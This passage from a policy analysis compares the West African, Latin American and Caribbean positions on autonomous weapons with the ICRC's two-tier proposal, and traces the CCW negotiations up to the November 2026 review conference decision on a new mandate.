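2. to strengthen regional cooperation and advance common positions that contribute to such a treaty;
3. to promote dialogue with international organisations, civil society, academics and others;
4. to endorse the process of working towards a common regional position, and to work together to implement it.

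Like the Belén Communiqué, the text accepts the outline of the two-tier approach but names neither of the bans the ICRC recommends. The word "specific" adds little because the representatives gave no details. In the preamble, they noted, rather than supported, Guterres's call to ban lethal autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and that nobody can use in compliance with IHL. His proposal is narrower than the ICRC's because it would allow anti-personnel autonomous weapons if their users could comply with IHL.

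The omission is unlikely to be an oversight. The representatives cited the Belén Communiqué and the CARICOM Declaration, and the latter contains both bans. They could also hear the case for a two-tier treaty at the conference. According to Article 36's *Sierra Leone Regional Conference*, the organization's managing director, Richard Moyes, spoke on an expert panel about prohibitions and regulations. The need for consensus may explain the omission, or some governments that are fighting insurgents may have wanted to keep their military options open.

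The representatives called meaningful human control "critical for upholding ethical, legal and humanitarian obligations", but only in the communiqué's preamble. Gberie later described the communiqué as supporting a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, which goes further than its commitments.

The delegates also did not adopt a common regional position, but endorsed a process for reaching one. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Timothy Kabba, had asked them to build a regional policy they could present to the world, according to This Day SL's *Sierra Leone hosts first regional conference on autonomous weapons*. The delegates' support for a treaty was not new, since the African Group had called in 2021 for a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. But Gberie pointed out that some ECOWAS members were outside the CCW or had not taken part in the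 global discussions, and the conference included them.

### Trafficking and armed groups

The representatives linked armed conflict, terrorism and internal disturbances in West Africa to inadequate international regulation of the arms trade. They expected that autonomous weapons would become easier to copy and trade, and so would reach criminal networks, terrorists and other armed groups. CARICOM states had raised a similar concern about gangs. But none of the four Freetown commitments deals with arms transfers.

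ECOWAS already has a convention on small arms and light weapons, adopted in 2006, that bars members from importing such arms without an exemption. ECOWAS can refuse the exemption if the arms might reach armed groups. At a meeting in Abuja, Nigeria, in September 2024, West African officials discussed the system's weaknesses, such as porous borders and some armed groups' ability to make their own weapons (ICRC, 2024).

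The convention grew out of a moratorium that was not legally binding, so West African governments have turned a political commitment on weapons into law before. They could introduce similar controls on armed drones and their components without waiting for the major powers. Such controls would address the governments' fear of trafficking more directly than a general call for a treaty would.

### The pledge for 2024–2028

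In Abuja, from 24 to 26 September 2024, the ICRC and ECOWAS held their 20th annual review of how West African states apply IHL. Eleven states sent experts; Burkina Faso, Liberia, Mali and Niger did not. The participants agreed to offer a joint pledge to the 34th International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, held in Geneva in late October.

The pledge, ECOWAS's *Promotion and Implementation of International Humanitarian Law (IHL) in West Africa*, covers 2024 to 2028. It includes commitments on children, humanitarian access and explosive weapons, and repeats the Freetown call for urgent negotiations on a treaty with specific prohibitions and regulations. It is voluntary and not legally binding. The experts made it subject to approval by their national authorities and set a submission deadline of 30 June 2025, so the final version may date from after the Geneva conference.

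The ICRC and ECOWAS were to prepare the draft together, yet the pledge mentions neither ban. It concerns regulating the "use" of autonomous weapons, whereas the ICRC also wanted to prohibit developing and transferring some of them. None of the indicators for measuring progress mentions autonomous weapons. The pledge's main practical value is probably that the ICRC can raise the subject again at each annual review.

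### The three regional texts compared

The Freetown communiqué is closer to the Belén communiqué than to the CARICOM declaration. The table compares all three with the ICRC's requests as they stood in March 2024.

| | ICRC submission | Belén Communiqué | CARICOM Declaration | Freetown Communiqué |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding treaty | Urgently needed | Promote its "urgent negotiation" | Work towards negotiating one | Support its "urgent negotiation" |
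| Ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons | Yes | Not named | Yes, in a version that adds "or uncontrollable" | Not named |
| Ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons | Yes | Not named | Yes | Not named |
| Limits on the rest | On targets, location, time and number of engagements, with supervision and deactivation | Regulations, without details | Regulations, without details | Regulations, without details |
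| Human control | Guiding principle, not necessarily a separate requirement | "Paramount" to maintain it | Part of the wording of the ban on unpredictable or uncontrollable weapons | "Critical", but only in the preamble |
| Forum for negotiation | None specified | CCW and "other multilateral fora" | Encourages work in the General Assembly and other inclusive forums | None specified |

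## From regional positions to the Geneva decision of November 2026

Eleven days after the Freetown conference, governments, experts and campaigners met in Vienna for "Humanity at the Crossroads", a conference on autonomous weapons that Austria hosted on 29 and 30 April 2024. The meeting could not open treaty negotiations, but Stop Killer Robots (2025) credits it with showing strong political will for legal limits, and the regional meetings with widening participation beyond the usual arms control forums.

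In July 2024, Guterres published the report that resolution 78/241 had requested. It reproduced the views the United Nations had received by 25 May. Latin America was well represented. Argentina, Costa Rica, Cuba, Guatemala, Honduras and Mexico sent their own submissions, and all 22 members of the Ibero-American Summit sent a joint one. Nine Latin American states also signed another joint text with Sierra Leone, Nigeria, Kazakhstan, the Philippines and Palestine. Sierra Leone was the only ECOWAS member to send its own submission. No CARICOM state sent anything, although CARICOM's was the only regional declaration that had named both of the ICRC's bans.

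Many states told Guterres that they supported the two-tier approach, which the report describes as banning weapons that nobody can use lawfully and regulating the others. The ban would cover an anti-personnel autonomous weapon only if its users could not comply with the law, and whether they can is disputed. But several states called it unethical to target humans with these weapons.

According to Stop Killer Robots, 161 states supported a second General Assembly resolution in late 2024. The resolution led to informal consultations in New York in May 2025. There, in *Preserving human control over the use of force*, Spoljaric (2025) raised the possible use of autonomous weapons by armed groups and in law enforcement, subjects that had concerned the Caribbean and West African conferences. She asked for negotiations on a treaty with prohibitions and restrictions but did not set out the two bans.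 She did not specify a forum, mentioning the United Nations, the CCW and "other settings".

In October 2025, CARICOM told the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, that its 14 members strongly supported efforts to establish a legally binding instrument. It described the 2023 declaration only as a commitment to meaningful human control and compliance with IHL, and did not mention the two specific bans that Caribbean states wanted. The statement had to cover everything from nuclear weapons to ammunition, so the omission is weak evidence of a change of position. The following month, the First Committee adopted another resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions.

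### The rolling text

Meanwhile, the CCW expert group had a mandate to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging the nature of that instrument, so the elements could end up in a treaty or in voluntary guidelines (United Nations, 2025). The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft in 2024 and revised it as states commented, so diplomats called it the rolling text.

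The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) follows the outline of the two-tier approach. It prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. This is close to the second half of the ICRC's test for unpredictable autonomous weapons, which concerns effects. The prohibitions contain no equivalent of the first half, which concerns whether the user understands what will trigger the weapon.

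The limits on other autonomous weapons resemble the ICRC's list. States should restrict the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of engagements. They should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, for example through machine learning during an attack, without human intervention. They should also be able to deactivate it in time, or fit it with a mechanism that destroys or disables it. However, these limits are worded with "should", whereas the ICRC wants binding limits.

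The December text contains no ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. It prohibits attacks on civilians, as existing law already does, but an army could still build a weapon that targets soldiers if it could comply with IHL when using it. On this point the text is much closer to the Belén and Freetown communiqués, which omitted the ban, than to the CARICOM Declaration.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) assesses the expert group's draft report of July 2026, which changed the text again. The ICRC welcomed requirements that the weapons' functioning be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. It objected that the draft still had no ban on weapons that target humans and no longer restricted targets to military objectives by nature, which the December text had expressed more vaguely as "military objects". The ICRC proposed wording to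 fill both gaps. Its proposed ban covered only developing and using anti-personnel autonomous weapons, while its March 2024 version had also covered producing, stockpiling and transferring them.

The ICRC also argued for this ban on the grounds that if armies develop such weapons, police and other security forces may use them outside armed conflict. Human rights law allows force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and the ICRC thinks an anti-personnel autonomous weapon would probably fail that standard. This argument brings the ICRC's position closer to Caribbean states' concerns about domestic security.

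Despite these gaps, the ICRC called the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations and urged states to adopt it. It evidently preferred to start negotiating and push for the missing provisions later. That was sensible if the alternative was several more years of discussion, but risky because under the consensus rule any state could keep them out.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after more cuts. Delegates discussed the cuts the following week at a preparatory meeting, for which the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* provides an automatic transcript. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Brazil said the group had removed references to reliability, predictability and traceability and weakened the prohibitions. In Brazil's view, the report no longer properly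 recognised the existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit.

If Brazil was right, the group had removed the nearest equivalent to the ICRC's first proposed ban, and it had never agreed to the second. Mexico regretted the weaker guarantees on predictability, and Cuba regretted the deletion of ethical considerations. Panama stressed that the elements were not binding and could not weaken existing prohibitions on indiscriminate weapons.

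France and Spain nevertheless said that the report followed the two-tier approach, while Cuba said it did not. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a prohibition. A list of what IHL already forbids, followed by some recommended precautions, formally has two tiers. But the ICRC wanted the first tier to add to existing law, and by that standard Cuba had the better argument.

### Where to negotiate

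The ICRC left the choice of forum open until 2026, when it asked states in its advocacy paper to use the CCW's November review conference to launch negotiations on a new protocol. In their second joint appeal, on 25 August, Guterres and the ICRC's president called the conference "the clearest path available" to negotiations on a treaty.

One reason to choose the CCW was that it already had a draft and legal and military experts who had spent years on it. The convention's protocol on blinding lasers had also banned those weapons before their use became widespread, and the ICRC presented this as a model. The main political argument for the CCW was that the big military powers take part in it. Singapore told the September meeting that a treaty without the states most capable of developing and using autonomous weapons would hardly be effective. South Africa warned that moving the talks elsewhere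 would deepen divisions.

Some governments from the three regions had also joined the CCW or supported negotiating within it. Trinidad and Tobago was not a party to the CCW when it hosted the CARICOM conference in 2023, but it had joined by November 2025, when the ICRC (2025) congratulated it. Colombia wanted negotiations within the convention, and Brazil considered the convention the best path but not a justification for indefinite delay.

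The first arguments for the General Assembly are that no state has a veto there and that its membership is open, which matters to the Caribbean states outside the CCW. By May 2025, Stop Killer Robots counted more than 120 states in favour of a treaty, well over half of the UN's 193 members. Løvold (2026) points out in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the CCW has not adopted a new protocol since 2003.

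The CCW deals with weapons in armed conflict, so it is poorly suited to CARICOM's concerns about gangs, policing and borders. In the Assembly, states could write a treaty that also applied in peacetime. The campaign made this argument in New York when it asked for action under human rights law as well as IHL.

Russia or the United States could help write a CCW protocol and then decline to join it, which weakens the claim that only the CCW can bind the major powers. Consensus also gives them a say in what other states may adopt. Their participation might still be worth that concession if it produced rules their armed forces would follow, but the September cuts showed how much other states might have to give up.

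Panama suggested looking at Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on an additional protocol and invite all states, including those outside the convention. That would answer the Caribbean objection about membership, although the conference might still work by consensus.

### The proposals before the conference

Support for negotiations within the CCW grew quickly. In November 2025, the ICRC cited 39 parties that considered the rolling text ready for negotiation. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties, and more than 70 states in all, that were prepared to negotiate on the basis of that text.

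In October, Brazil, Mexico and Panama joined Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand in the majority's main proposal, which called for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October, Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the review conference's committee on autonomous weapons, circulated a slower timetable as a first attempt at a compromise. It provided for 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

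On 29 October, the First Committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", which need not be a treaty. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. The United States had supported the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, but that resolution only requested a report.

In September, Russia restated its view that existing law was enough and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. It accepted that humans must control them but wanted each state to decide how. It was ready to continue discussions in the expert group but opposed taking the subject to any other forum.

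The United States argued less categorically that the group needed more time to work out how existing rules apply and when states should review modifications to a weapon. It asked for a mandate of several years, with subgroups on technical and legal questions, and for voluntary exchanges about national practice. These are real questions, but a treaty negotiation can deal with them too, as New Zealand argued when it called for negotiations to include the issues on which the group had failed to agree.

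CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) groups Israel with Russia and the United States as large arms producers whose opposition weakened the final agreement.

### The review conference of 16–21 November 2026

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with a procedural dispute. *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026) reported that day that Russia had disrupted the proceedings over the rights of observers. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on reports by Politico and NPR, says that Russia kept out observers including the European Union, and that delegates got around its veto by talking informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

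By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to the headline count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey had resisted binding rules, besides the three countries that critics usually named. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany supported an "international instrument" but not specifically a binding protocol.

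Negotiators announced a deal at 4:30 on Saturday morning, 21 November. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Brazil, Austria, Belgium and Ireland had softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Under the decision, states will "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons under IHL, and the expert group will report in 2028. The decision does not mention a legally binding instrument.

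| | Task | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Previous mandate | Formulate "elements of an instrument", without prejudging its nature | 2024–2026 |
| Brazil, Mexico, Panama and four others | Negotiate a draft protocol | 25 days, with a draft in 2027 |
| Schialer's proposal | Negotiate a draft protocol | 30 days over two years, with a draft by 2028 |
| United States | Discuss optional guidelines | Five years |
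| Decision of 21 November | "Elaborate" an instrument of unspecified legal force | Report in 2028 |

The new mandate goes further than the old one because the group must now work on an instrument, not just its elements. The mandate's term "elaborate" can mean drafting a text, and Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, read it that way. Its foreign ministry, in a release reproduced by Ziegler, called the result a significant step forward and a mandate to "begin drafting an instrument". But the term does not commit anyone to a treaty, so Russia and the United States can accept the mandate and still insist on voluntary guidelines in 2028.

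The ICRC had asked for binding rules within a year and said it regretted the outcome. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Associated Press, in ABC News, 2026) reports that Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could be seen as a glass half full or half empty. Guterres had wanted a binding deal by the end of 2026, when he leaves office. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

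Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told the Associated Press that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, and that diplomats were "very slow".
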